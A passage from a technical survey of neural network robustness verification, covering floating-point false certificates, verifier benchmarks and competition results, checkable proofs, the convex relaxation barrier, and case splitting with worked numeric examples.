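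A loose verifier's lower bound is usually well below the true minimum, so the verifier might seem safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it is, using a certifier that takes the very cautious approach of bounding how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so only the deployed network rounds.

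Murray's search starts from a test image and finds a nearby image with another label. Binary search along the line between them finds a point $x_1$ at the decision boundary. The search then moves away from $x_1$ to find the farthest point $x_0$ that the certifier still reports as robust at a radius that includes $x_1$.

The search found false certificates for all three single-precision networks, which classify digits, clothing and small photographs, but the radii were far too small to matter for the classification task. The problem was more serious in float16 and bfloat16, another 16-bit format, where some radii were large enough to be meaningful. In double precision the effect was still detectable but much smaller. These results show that looseness alone doesn't prevent false certificates, but they don't show how often a certificate for an ordinary test image is false, because the search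 picks its own inputs and radii.

### Leaving room for rounding

Suppose that, for every input in the box, the device computes each label's score to within $E$ of the exact score. The computed margin is then at least the exact margin minus $2E$. A minimum above $2E$ therefore proves robustness for the device, but a smaller positive minimum proves it only for exact arithmetic.

$E$ has to hold for every input in the box, so the verifier must derive it from the pre-activation bounds, not from a single forward pass. The later weights also amplify errors from early layers.

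Murray develops such an allowance for ReLU networks and $\ell_2$ distance, and checks the main results in the proof assistant Rocq. The rounding model fails on overflow, when a number becomes too large for the format, so the theory first requires a condition that rules this out. It then bounds the difference between exact and rounded scores layer by layer. For a known set of test inputs, running the network in high precision gives a smaller allowance. With the allowance, the certifier no longer issues the false certificates that the search had found, and Murray reports that certification remains practical.

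The theory assumes that the device computes each activation without error, which is true of ReLU because it only compares a number with zero. Computing the sigmoid does introduce error, so the results don't cover the networks in the main experiments of Lin and colleagues. Verifying those networks would need an additional error term at every neuron.

### Testing verifiers on cases with known answers

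Ordinary programming errors, like rounding, can produce false certificates. The adversarial examples planted by Zhou and colleagues can reveal these errors, because any verifier that certifies a box containing one must be wrong. They tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three.

On one network with an average-pooling layer and nine hidden adversarial examples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified all nine boxes when they split cases on neurons. Both tools use the same bound-propagation library, which assumed that neighbouring pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps and gave no warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, certified 29 of 30 boxes on three other networks. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to a commercial solver, but the cause remains unknown.

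The competition adopted a version of this benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every instance has a counterexample. This makes errors easy to spot, but it also means developers can know the right answer in advance. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary inputs to prevent this.

The 2026 competition also included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. The right answer is known for each network, so these tests can reveal false proofs as well as missed counterexamples.

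For most other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the counterexample through the network. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both counted as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output constraints hold only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against a tool that claims a proof. The organisers also fix the version of the software that runs the network, because whether a borderline counterexample is valid can depend on the system.

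Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 of these, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck, which came second overall, had none. Vibecheck's developers wrote it over two months with an AI coding tool.

A clean record is limited evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless somebody finds a counterexample. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and a search for extreme values, and its developers describe its positive answers as unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

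### Proofs that a small program can check

Users need not trust a large verifier if it outputs a proof that a much smaller program can check. For a linear program, the verifier adds the constraint that the competing label scores at least as high as the assigned one. If the resulting constraints have no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The weights in that sum, called multipliers, can serve as the proof.

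For the small network with $c = 0.8$ on $[-1, 1]$, four constraints are enough:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $0.8 - h_1 + 2h_2 \le 0$ | 1 |
| $h_1 - \tfrac12 x - \tfrac12 \le 0$ | 1 |
| $-h_2 \le 0$ | 1.5 |
| $x - 0.5 - h_2 \le 0$ | 0.5 |

All the variables cancel in the weighted sum, which leaves $0.05 \le 0$. However the solver found the multipliers, the checker only has to verify the addition and confirm that each constraint follows from the network and the box. The second constraint relies on the bounds $[-1, 1]$ for the first neuron, so a complete proof must justify those bounds too.

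Marabou can produce proofs of this kind by building a proof tree while it solves, as *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes. The tree branches each time the verifier splits a ReLU neuron into its on and off cases. Each leaf contains multipliers that combine the program's equations into a single equation that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. As with safe bounds, any multipliers give a valid equation, so an inaccurate multiplier can make a proof fail, but it can't make a false proof pass if the checker calculates exactly.

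*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports a test of this mechanism on 113 queries for which Marabou had found that no counterexample exists. The checker could not derive a contradiction at 77 leaves of the proof trees. These failures, probably caused by rounding in the solver, leave the affected proofs incomplete but don't show that the properties are false.

Proof production takes memory as well as time. Marabou stores the multipliers that justify the current bounds of every variable. For the digit classifier with six layers of 500 neurons, this could mean about 20 million numbers for the upper bounds and another 20 million for the lower bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of the proof tree can also be exponential in the number of neurons. Twenty successive splits on every branch would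 give about a million leaves.

Marabou's built-in checker, written in C++, can also make rounding errors because it uses floating point, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, which lets its developers prove that the checker accepts only valid contradictions. Some steps remain outside the proof. For example, Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording, so an error at that stage would go unnoticed.

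Only certain verifiers can produce proofs so far, and they support proofs for only some of their features. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Bound propagation seems well suited to producing such proofs, because a checker given the final slopes for every bound could repeat the backward passes once with outward rounding and skip the gradient steps.

A checked proof still applies only to exact arithmetic unless the query accounts for the device's rounding error. One way to do this is to replace the first constraint in the table with $0.8 - h_1 + 2h_2 \le 2E$. The same multipliers then give $0.05 \le 2E$, a contradiction if $E < 0.025$.

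## How much precision the linear relaxation loses

Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the relaxation error, which was 0.25 for the small network on $[-1, 1]$. In trained networks, this relaxation error leaves robust images without a certificate.

### The best linear program against exact answers

Salman and colleagues measured the loss with the most precise linear program that relaxes each neuron separately. It uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable ReLU neuron, and its pre-activation bounds come from solving further linear programs over the earlier layers. A network with 10,000 neurons requires solving roughly 10,000 linear programs per image, and the whole study required around 100 million linear programs.

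The experiments used the linear relaxation to bound the robust error, which is the percentage of test images that the network mislabels somewhere in the box of allowed input changes. The percentage of images with a known adversarial example is a lower bound on the robust error, and the percentage without a certificate is an upper bound. The experiments also ran a PGD attack, the backward pass of Wong and Kolter with fixed slopes, and a mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour per image. The mixed-integer solver gives the exact robust error if it finishes on every image, and a range otherwise.

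The networks in this table classify digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Adversarial training uses images that PGD has altered, and certified training is Wong and Kolter's training against the bound. The last two columns are upper bounds:

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Test error | PGD | Mixed-integer solver | Linear program | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
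| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network with perturbations of up to 0.1, the true robust error is at most 34.37%, but the linear program fails to certify 61.59% of the test images. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust but uncertified. The backward pass overestimates the robust error by at least 37 points, and solving the linear programs exactly removes only about 10 of those points.

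Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify on ten digit images, and for the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. One version of the linear program took its pre-activation bounds from the backward pass, so that only the final bound came from an LP solver. These are average radii:

| Network | Training | Backward pass | Final LP only | LPs throughout | PGD |
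|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 | Adversarial | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| 9 layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Small convolutional | Certified | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius from PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the radius from the best linear program. The minimal perturbation lies between the two, so part of the gap may come from a weak attack. Untrained networks had ratios of roughly 2 to 4, so the looseness doesn't come from training.

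Ten images is a small sample, and the LP searches moved in steps of 5% of the backward pass's radius. Several LP radii in the full results are exactly one step above the backward pass's radius. Small differences between the LP columns therefore mean little, but a 5% error can't explain a factor of two.

### Why certified training narrows the gap

With certified training at 0.1, the linear program's bound is less than 3 points above the exact robust error. At 0.3, the bound is closer to the exact value than the attack's estimate is. The mixed-integer solver also finished on every image for these networks, but not for the others.

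Training against a bound penalises a network for both real adversarial examples and looseness in the relaxation, because either one lowers the bound. Training therefore moves the weights towards values for which the relaxation is accurate, mostly by making neurons stable. This also helps the mixed-integer solver, because a stable neuron needs no 0–1 variable.

The small network illustrates this. With $c = 0.6$, its true minimum margin is $0.1$, but the linear program returns $-0.15$ and so cannot certify it. If we change the first neuron to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ and raise $c$ to $1.6$, the true minimum is still $0.1$, at $x = 0.5$. But the first neuron is now on throughout the box, so the linear program returns exactly $0.1$ and certifies the network.

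A network with few unstable neurons is close to affine on each box, so it has less freedom to fit the data. In the table, certified training at 0.3 raises the test error to 39.22%, and an accurate bound is of little use for a classifier that poor.

The benefit is also less clear on CIFAR-10, where PGD's radius was 1.5 to 1.8 times the LP radius after certified training and 1.3 to 1.8 times after adversarial training. This may be because the comparison involved larger radii than the training did. The networks were trained at a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, while the LP certified average radii of 0.049 to 0.087.

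Salman and colleagues point out that a loose relaxation can still be good for training. Interval arithmetic is looser than any method in the tables, but with careful tuning it had become one of the best ways to train networks with high certified accuracy.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the convex hull of a ReLU neuron's graph, the smallest convex region that contains it. The lower bound from a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately therefore can't exceed the minimum of a linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable neuron and the tightest pre-activation bounds such programs can compute. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

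The barrier applies to interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. The linear program in the tables reaches this barrier, so none of these methods could have a smaller gap on the same networks.

The barrier also applies to the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem. A verifier can form this dual by attaching multipliers to the exact equations $h = \sigma(z)$, without triangle relaxations, and weak duality still gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that, given the same pre-activation bounds, the best bound from this dual equals the one from the dual of the best relaxation. Since strong duality holds for the relaxed problem, both duals give the same bound as the best relaxation itself.

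The reason is that, once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron has its own small minimisation:

$$\min_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \; \mu z - \lambda\,\sigma(z).$$

The objective is linear in $(z, h)$, so its minimum over the activation's graph equals its minimum over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle. The exact graph therefore gives no better bound than the triangle.

For the small network's first neuron, $\lambda = 1$ and the best $\mu$ is $\tfrac12$. The expression $\tfrac12 z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $-0.5$ at $z = -1$, $0$ at $z = 0$ and $-0.5$ at $z = 1$. The impossible point halfway between the two ends, $z = 0$ with $h = 0.5$, also gives $-0.5$, so excluding it doesn't raise the minimum. The complete dual reaches $c - 0.75$, the same value as the linear program, while the exact minimum is $c - 0.5$.

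The theorem requires that no two outputs of an activation layer share an input. ReLU, the sigmoid and max pooling over non-overlapping windows satisfy this. The theorem doesn't cover semidefinite relaxations, case splits or constraints that link several neurons, all of which can bypass the barrier.

### Where the precision goes

Salman and colleagues list several sources of looseness. One is that the relaxation treats the neurons of a layer separately. If two neurons both receive $x$ on $[-1, 1]$, their outputs are always equal, but at $x = 0$ their triangles allow one output to be $0.5$ and the other $0$.

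These errors compound across layers. If a neuron in the next layer receives the difference between these two outputs, its pre-activation is always zero, but the linear program can only bound it to $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The neuron therefore counts as unstable and gets its own triangle, which allows an output of up to $0.5$. A weight of 10 in the following layer increases the error to as much as 5.

The radii above fit this explanation. In the network with nine layers of 500 neurons, using an LP solver only for the final bound raised the certified radius by 6%. Also using it for the pre-activation bounds raised the radius by a further 30%. In the network with two layers, this second step made no measurable difference.

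The number of unstable neurons also affects precision, since each one adds a triangle to the relaxation. In ordinarily trained convolutional networks, the median ratio of PGD's radius to the LP radius rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the layers became eight times as wide. Doubling the number of convolutional layers raised the ratio from 2.2 to 4.7 after ordinary training, but it stayed at about 1.6 after adversarial training. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) similarly concludes from a preliminary mathematical analysis that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network's configuration.

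*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss into geometric loss and functional loss. Geometric loss arises when a verifier encloses the pre-activations that a layer can actually have in a larger, simpler set, such as a box. Functional loss arises when the verifier's linear bounds are not the best possible on that set. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss on its boxes, so for a given layer the imprecision comes from the boxes.

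In the small network, the possible pairs of pre-activations $(x, x - 0.5)$ form a diagonal segment, but the verifier's linear bounds must hold on the whole square around it. If a bound only had to hold on the segment, it could be the constant $c - 0.5$, which is the exact minimum. This constant is not a valid bound on the square, because the square also contains the point $(1, 0)$, where the margin would be $c - 1$.

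Chiu and colleagues study $\ell_2$ perturbations, for which the input region is a ball and boxes fit badly. In 784 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Their method takes a set that encloses one layer's outputs, applies the next layer's affine map to it, keeps the resulting set, and adjusts the linear bounds to fit that set.

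On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised the share of test images with a certificate by between 17% and 57.5%, presumably in percentage points, over the best earlier methods. The networks had not been trained to limit their Lipschitz constants, and earlier $\ell_2$ methods had worked well mainly on networks with such training. These gains don't carry over directly to $\ell_\infty$ boxes, where Chiu and colleagues consider bound propagation already highly effective. The gap for an $\ell_\infty$ region can be small, as it was for the convolutional classifier that Kern and colleagues tested.

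### How RobustVerifier performed

Lin and colleagues tested their linear program on sigmoid networks for digits, traffic signs and photographs. On the digits, they allowed changes only in a block of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner. They compared RobustVerifier with interval arithmetic alone and with their own extension of NEVER, a verifier from 2010. The table gives the percentage of images that each tool settled:

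| $\varepsilon$ | Layers | RobustVerifier | Intervals | Extended NEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 95.94% | 92.56% | 90.39% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 87.90% | 83.88% | 64.65% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 70.56% | 65.32% | 45.74% |
| 0.20 | 6 | 72.33% | 51.84% | 50.24% |
| 0.20 | 8 | 50.58% | 29.02% | 27.79% |
| 0.20 | 9 | 45.90% | 33.28% | 31.63% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 34.65% | 14.19% | 12.40% |

The rates fall as the perturbations grow, and even faster as the networks get deeper. Lin and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors that accumulate from layer to layer, which agrees with the results of Salman and colleagues. The linear program's advantage over intervals also grows with depth. Its rate is a few percentage points higher at five layers and more than twice as high at ten.

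The rate counts both proofs of robustness and adversarial examples, so it doesn't directly give the number of certificates. The interval column gives a lower bound on that number, because intervals can only prove robustness, and a correct version of the linear program (unlike the one printed in the paper) certifies every image that they certify. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ with five layers, at least 83.88 of the 87.90 points must therefore be proofs. With ten layers, only 14.19 of the 34.65 points are guaranteed to be proofs, and the rest could be mostly proofs or mostly adversarial examples.

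It is also unclear how many of the undecided images were robust, because Lin and colleagues did not run a separate attack or an exact solver. Salman and colleagues reported results for both a PGD attack and a mixed-integer solver.

Verification is much easier when only the corner block can change than in the usual task, where every pixel can. The block contains 25 of the 784 pixels, so at the same $\varepsilon$ and with weights of similar size, the intervals entering the first layer's neurons are about 31 times narrower. The corner is also black in almost every digit image. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its pixel, so weights on pixels that are always black keep the random values they started with. The test is therefore weak evidence about changes to the digit itself. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, where every pixel could change, the same enclosure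 certified average radii below 0.07 on the digit networks in the earlier table.

The baselines are also weak. Extended NEVER did worse than plain interval arithmetic in every row, so beating it proves little. CROWN, published the year before, already handled sigmoid networks and would have been a more informative comparison.

Each row of the depth results comes from a different trained network, with between 40 and 100 neurons per hidden layer. Intervals settled more images for the nine-layer network than for the eight-layer one, which suggests that other differences between the networks matter as well as depth.

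On traffic signs, the allowed change was at most 0.05 in one colour channel of a 3 × 3 block, or 9 of the 3,072 input values. RobustVerifier certified examples that the other two tools could not. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it returned many adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues show a few images of each kind but give no percentages.

The photographs come from Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 categories. Lin and colleagues state that RobustVerifier settled more than 82% of the images in every experiment, and that these networks have at least 180,000 neurons. They are almost certainly counting the inputs, because most of the photographs have 300 × 200 pixels and three colour channels, which makes exactly 180,000 values. The hidden layers have only 40 to 150 neurons each, so even ten of them would contain at most 1,500. The difficulty of the linear program depends mainly on these hidden neurons,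 and most of the inputs are fixed, since only a 40 × 40 block can change.

Lin and colleagues also don't report the networks' accuracy. A network that gives every photograph the same label would be robust everywhere, and a small fully connected sigmoid network may well be a poor classifier for 101 categories. The 82% is therefore weak evidence that the method scales to practical image classifiers.

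### Functions that single-neuron relaxations cannot bound exactly

Certified training raises the possibility of eliminating the loss of precision by computing the same function with a different network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) investigates which continuous piecewise linear functions have a network for which the analysis is precise, meaning that it returns the exact lowest and highest output on every input box.

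For functions of one input, the answers are:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| All neurons of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

A convex function can be written as a straight line plus ReLU neurons with positive weights. The triangle's two lower lines reproduce each ReLU exactly, so the minimum is exact. The maximum is also exact, because a convex function has its maximum at one end of the interval, and the upper line touches the ReLU at both ends. The margin of the small network is not convex, because its slope goes from $0$ to $-1$ and then to $1$. The first neuron has a negative weight, so the minimum depends on the upper line in the middle of the interval, where that line lies above the ReLU.

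The triangle is also exact for more of the networks that compute a given function. Each ReLU in such a sum can rise to the left or to the right of its bend, so a function with ten bends can be written in 1,024 ways. The triangle is exact for all of them, while DeepPoly with a lower slope of zero is exact for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that more precise relaxations could therefore make it possible to train better networks, if researchers can solve the optimisation problems that come with them.

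With two inputs, the triangle already fails on the larger of two numbers, $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. On the square $[0, 1]^2$, the pre-activation $x - y$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so the upper line gives

$$\max(x, y) \le y + \tfrac12(x - y + 1) = \tfrac12(x + y + 1).$$

At $x = y = 1$ this upper bound on $\max(x, y)$ is $1.5$, although the true maximum is $1$. A classifier with margin $c - \max(x, y)$ is robust on this square when $c$ is above $1$, but the linear program certifies it only when $c$ is above $1.5$.

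Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network avoids this problem, however large it is:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so some point on the line $x = y$ has a small square around it where every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on that line.
2. On this square, the whole network can be replaced by a linear function plus a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, without making the triangle analysis any looser.
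3. To compute the maximum, this simpler network has to be $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, whose upper bound is too high.

The failure is striking because the maximum never decreases as either input increases, so its values at two corners of the box give its exact range. But the theorem only rules out exact bounds, and a small error is often harmless because a certificate needs only a positive lower bound. On a square with sides of length $s$, the simple network's error is $s/2$, so it shrinks with the square. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network approximating the function for which even interval arithmetic is accurate to within that error. This doesn't imply that training will find such a network.

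Considering all the neurons of a layer together doesn't solve the problem in general either. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$, where the first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

and the rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is at most $1$, and otherwise at least one of them is zero. The output is therefore never below $1$. But the first layer can produce both $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so any convex region that contains its outputs also contains the midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the output would be $0$. Constraints on the later layers can't remove this point, because each layer's relaxation has to accept everything that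 the previous one allows.

Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. Scaling alone can make any nonzero error this large, since multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also multiplies the error by ten. More importantly, they extend the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and to sigmoid networks. Joint relaxations still have an advantage over the triangle relaxation, because every continuous piecewise linear function, including the maximum, can be computed by some network that they bound exactly.

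## Tighter constraints and case splits for undecided inputs

With $c = 0.6$, the small network is robust on $[-1, 1]$, but the linear program returns $-0.15$ and leaves robustness undecided. A verifier can close this gap by splitting the problem into easier cases or by adding constraints that link several neurons, and the strongest tools do both.

### Splitting a neuron into on and off

For any input, the first neuron is either off, with $x \le 0$ and $h_1 = 0$, or on, with $x \ge 0$ and $h_1 = x$. Each case replaces the neuron's triangle with an equation and adds one inequality:

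- Off: the margin is $0.6 + 2h_2$, so its minimum is $0.6$.
- On: the margin is $0.6 - x + 2h_2$. Its minimum is $0.1$, at $x = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$.

Every input in the box belongs to at least one case, and both minima are positive, so the network is robust. This could not be proved with the original linear program, but one split was enough.

The choice of neuron matters:

| Split | Minimum when off | Minimum when on |
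|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second neuron, old bounds | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Second neuron, new bounds | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Splitting the second neuron does not change the first neuron's triangle, and the spurious point at $x = 0.5$ satisfies the constraints of both cases. But the split also narrows the input to $[-1, 0.5]$ in one case and $[0.5, 1]$ in the other. If the verifier recomputes the first neuron's bounds from these ranges, the new constraints exclude the spurious point.

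Branch and bound repeats such splits until nothing is left undecided:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin in an open case.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on an input from this case. If the label is wrong, stop, because the network is not robust.
4. If the label is right, split an unstable neuron and return to step 1 with both new cases.

With $c = 0.4$, the "on" case of the first neuron has a minimum of $-0.1$ at $x = 0.5$. A forward pass confirms that this input is an adversarial example, so the verifier can skip the "off" case.

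Splitting only adds constraints, so if the linear programs are solved exactly, a new case can't have a lower minimum than the case it came from. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, its linear program represents the network exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but $k$ unstable neurons can lead to $2^k$ cases, so in practice it relies on closing most branches early.

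*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a rule for choosing which neuron to split. The rule estimates how high the lower bound would be after each possible split and picks the most promising one. The estimate reuses linear bounds from the existing backward pass, so the verifier doesn't have to run a new pass for every candidate.

A verifier can also split the input box. Halving each coordinate once gives 32 boxes for the five-input collision-avoidance network, but $2^{784}$ for a digit image. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks, as Ladner and colleagues report.

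### Bounding the cases without an LP solver

Branch and bound may have to examine thousands of cases, so a fast bound is valuable. The backward pass is fast, but its basic form can't use the inequality that a split adds. β-CROWN solves this by giving each split a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$.

Take the case where the second neuron is off, so $x \le 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$. The term $\beta(x - 0.5)$ is never positive here, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid:

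$$\text{margin} \ge 0.6 - \tfrac12(x + 1) + \beta(x - 0.5).$$

With $\beta = 0$, the pass uses the worst input in the whole box, $x = 1$, and returns $-0.4$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $-0.15$, which equals the linear program's minimum with the old bounds. The same method lowers the upper bound on the first neuron's pre-activation from 1 to 0.5, which changes the upper line to $h_1 \le \tfrac13(x + 1)$. With this new line and $\beta = \tfrac13$, the margin is at least $0.1$.

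Gradient steps adjust the $\beta$ multipliers together with the slopes. In the version that Chiu and colleagues use, each new case starts from its parent's optimised multipliers, so a few steps are enough. A graphics processor can also bound many cases at once.

How much splitting helps depends on the network. Chiu and colleagues tested a fully connected digit classifier with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 1. α-CROWN, which doesn't split, certified 1.5% of the images in an average of 1.4 seconds. With splitting, β-CROWN certified 39% in 49 seconds. On a large convolutional digit classifier at radius 0.3, neither certified any images, and β-CROWN reached its 150-second limit every time.

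### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer program leaves the case splits to a general-purpose solver. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds $\underline{z} < 0 < \overline{z}$, it adds a variable $\delta$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \overline{z}\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - \underline{z}(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

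If $\delta = 1$, the last inequality becomes $h \le z$, so $h = z$. If $\delta = 0$, the third becomes $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$. In each case, the other of these two inequalities only restates a bound on $z$.

The solver starts by allowing $\delta$ to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The third inequality then requires $\delta \ge h/\overline{z}$, and the fourth requires $\delta \le 1 - (h - z)/|\underline{z}|$. A suitable $\delta$ exists exactly when the first limit is no higher than the second, which simplifies to

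$$h \le \frac{\overline{z}}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}\,(z - \underline{z}).$$

This is the upper line of the triangle, so the solver starts from the same relaxation as before. At the spurious point, where $x = 0.5$ and $h_1 = 0.75$, the two limits both give $\delta = 0.75$. The first neuron is therefore neither on nor off, so the solver can split on that neuron.

Any valid pre-activation bounds give the correct final answer, but loose ones make the search longer. If a verifier used $[-10, 10]$ for the first neuron instead of $[-1, 1]$, the initial minimum would be $c - 5.25$ instead of $c - 0.75$. In a large network with bounds this loose, the verifier could close almost no cases early. Tight bounds also leave fewer binary variables.

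Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake made this practical in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). They bound every neuron with a fast method, then use slower methods only where a tighter bound could still help. This let them verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons, far more than earlier complete verifiers could handle. For one digit classifier and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others.

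Such neuron counts can be misleading, because how hard a network is to verify depends on how many of its neurons are unstable. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, any value $z$ equals $t + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - z)$, so a stable neuron that outputs $z$ unchanged can become two neurons that both switch at $z = t$.

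### Splitting a sigmoid

A verifier can split a sigmoid, even though it has no on and off states, by dividing its pre-activation interval and enclosing the curve separately on each part. GenBaB adds this kind of split to bound propagation for general nonlinear functions.

In the earlier example with margin $7\sigma(x_1 + x_2) - \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, the smallest-area lines gave a lower bound of $-0.075$, while the true minimum is $0.334$. The first neuron's interval is $[-2, 2]$. If the verifier splits it at 0 and draws new smallest-area lines, the lower half still has a negative bound, $-0.021$. If it splits at $-1$, the bounds are $0.228$ for the lower part and $1.149$ for the upper part. Both are positive, which proves robustness. The second split works better because the worst input gives this neuron a pre-activation of $-2$, and the shorter interval $[-2, -1]$ allows a more accurate line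 there.

A ReLU needs at most one split to become exact, but a sigmoid always retains some error. On short intervals, halving the length reduces this error to about a quarter, so repeated splitting eventually certifies any network whose true minimum is positive. But the number of cases has no fixed limit, and the search may never end if the true minimum is exactly zero.

### What separate triangles miss

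Consider a network with two inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and two neurons that share them:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

When both neurons are on, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is that neuron's pre-activation, which is also at most 2. So the margin is never below $0.5$.

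The triangles allow much more. Both pre-activations lie in $[-2, 2]$, so the upper lines give

$$h_1 + h_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 2) = x_1 + 2 \le 3,$$

and the linear program returns $-0.5$. Splitting one neuron isn't enough. When the first neuron is on, the linear program can still choose $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, although the real $h_2$ is 0 there. The verifier would have to split the second neuron as well.

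A single extra constraint, $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, gives the exact minimum without any splits. It involves both neurons, so the convex relaxation barrier doesn't apply to it.

To find such a constraint, a verifier can fix the left-hand side and compute the smallest valid limit on the right. In this example, it could check all four combinations of the two neurons being on or off. The sum is at most 0 when both neurons are off and at most 2 in the other three combinations, so the limit is 2. The verifier can then use the constraint in every later linear program without repeating this small case split.

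### Joint constraints for selected neurons

PRIMA and similar tools compute joint constraints throughout the network. Shmuel and Katz argue that this takes too long on larger networks, and they compute these constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons by adapting a rule for deciding which neuron to split, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting also has a triangle relaxation that is too loose.

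For a group of $d$ neurons, their constraints have the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} e_k\,(h_k - s_k z_k) \le t,$$

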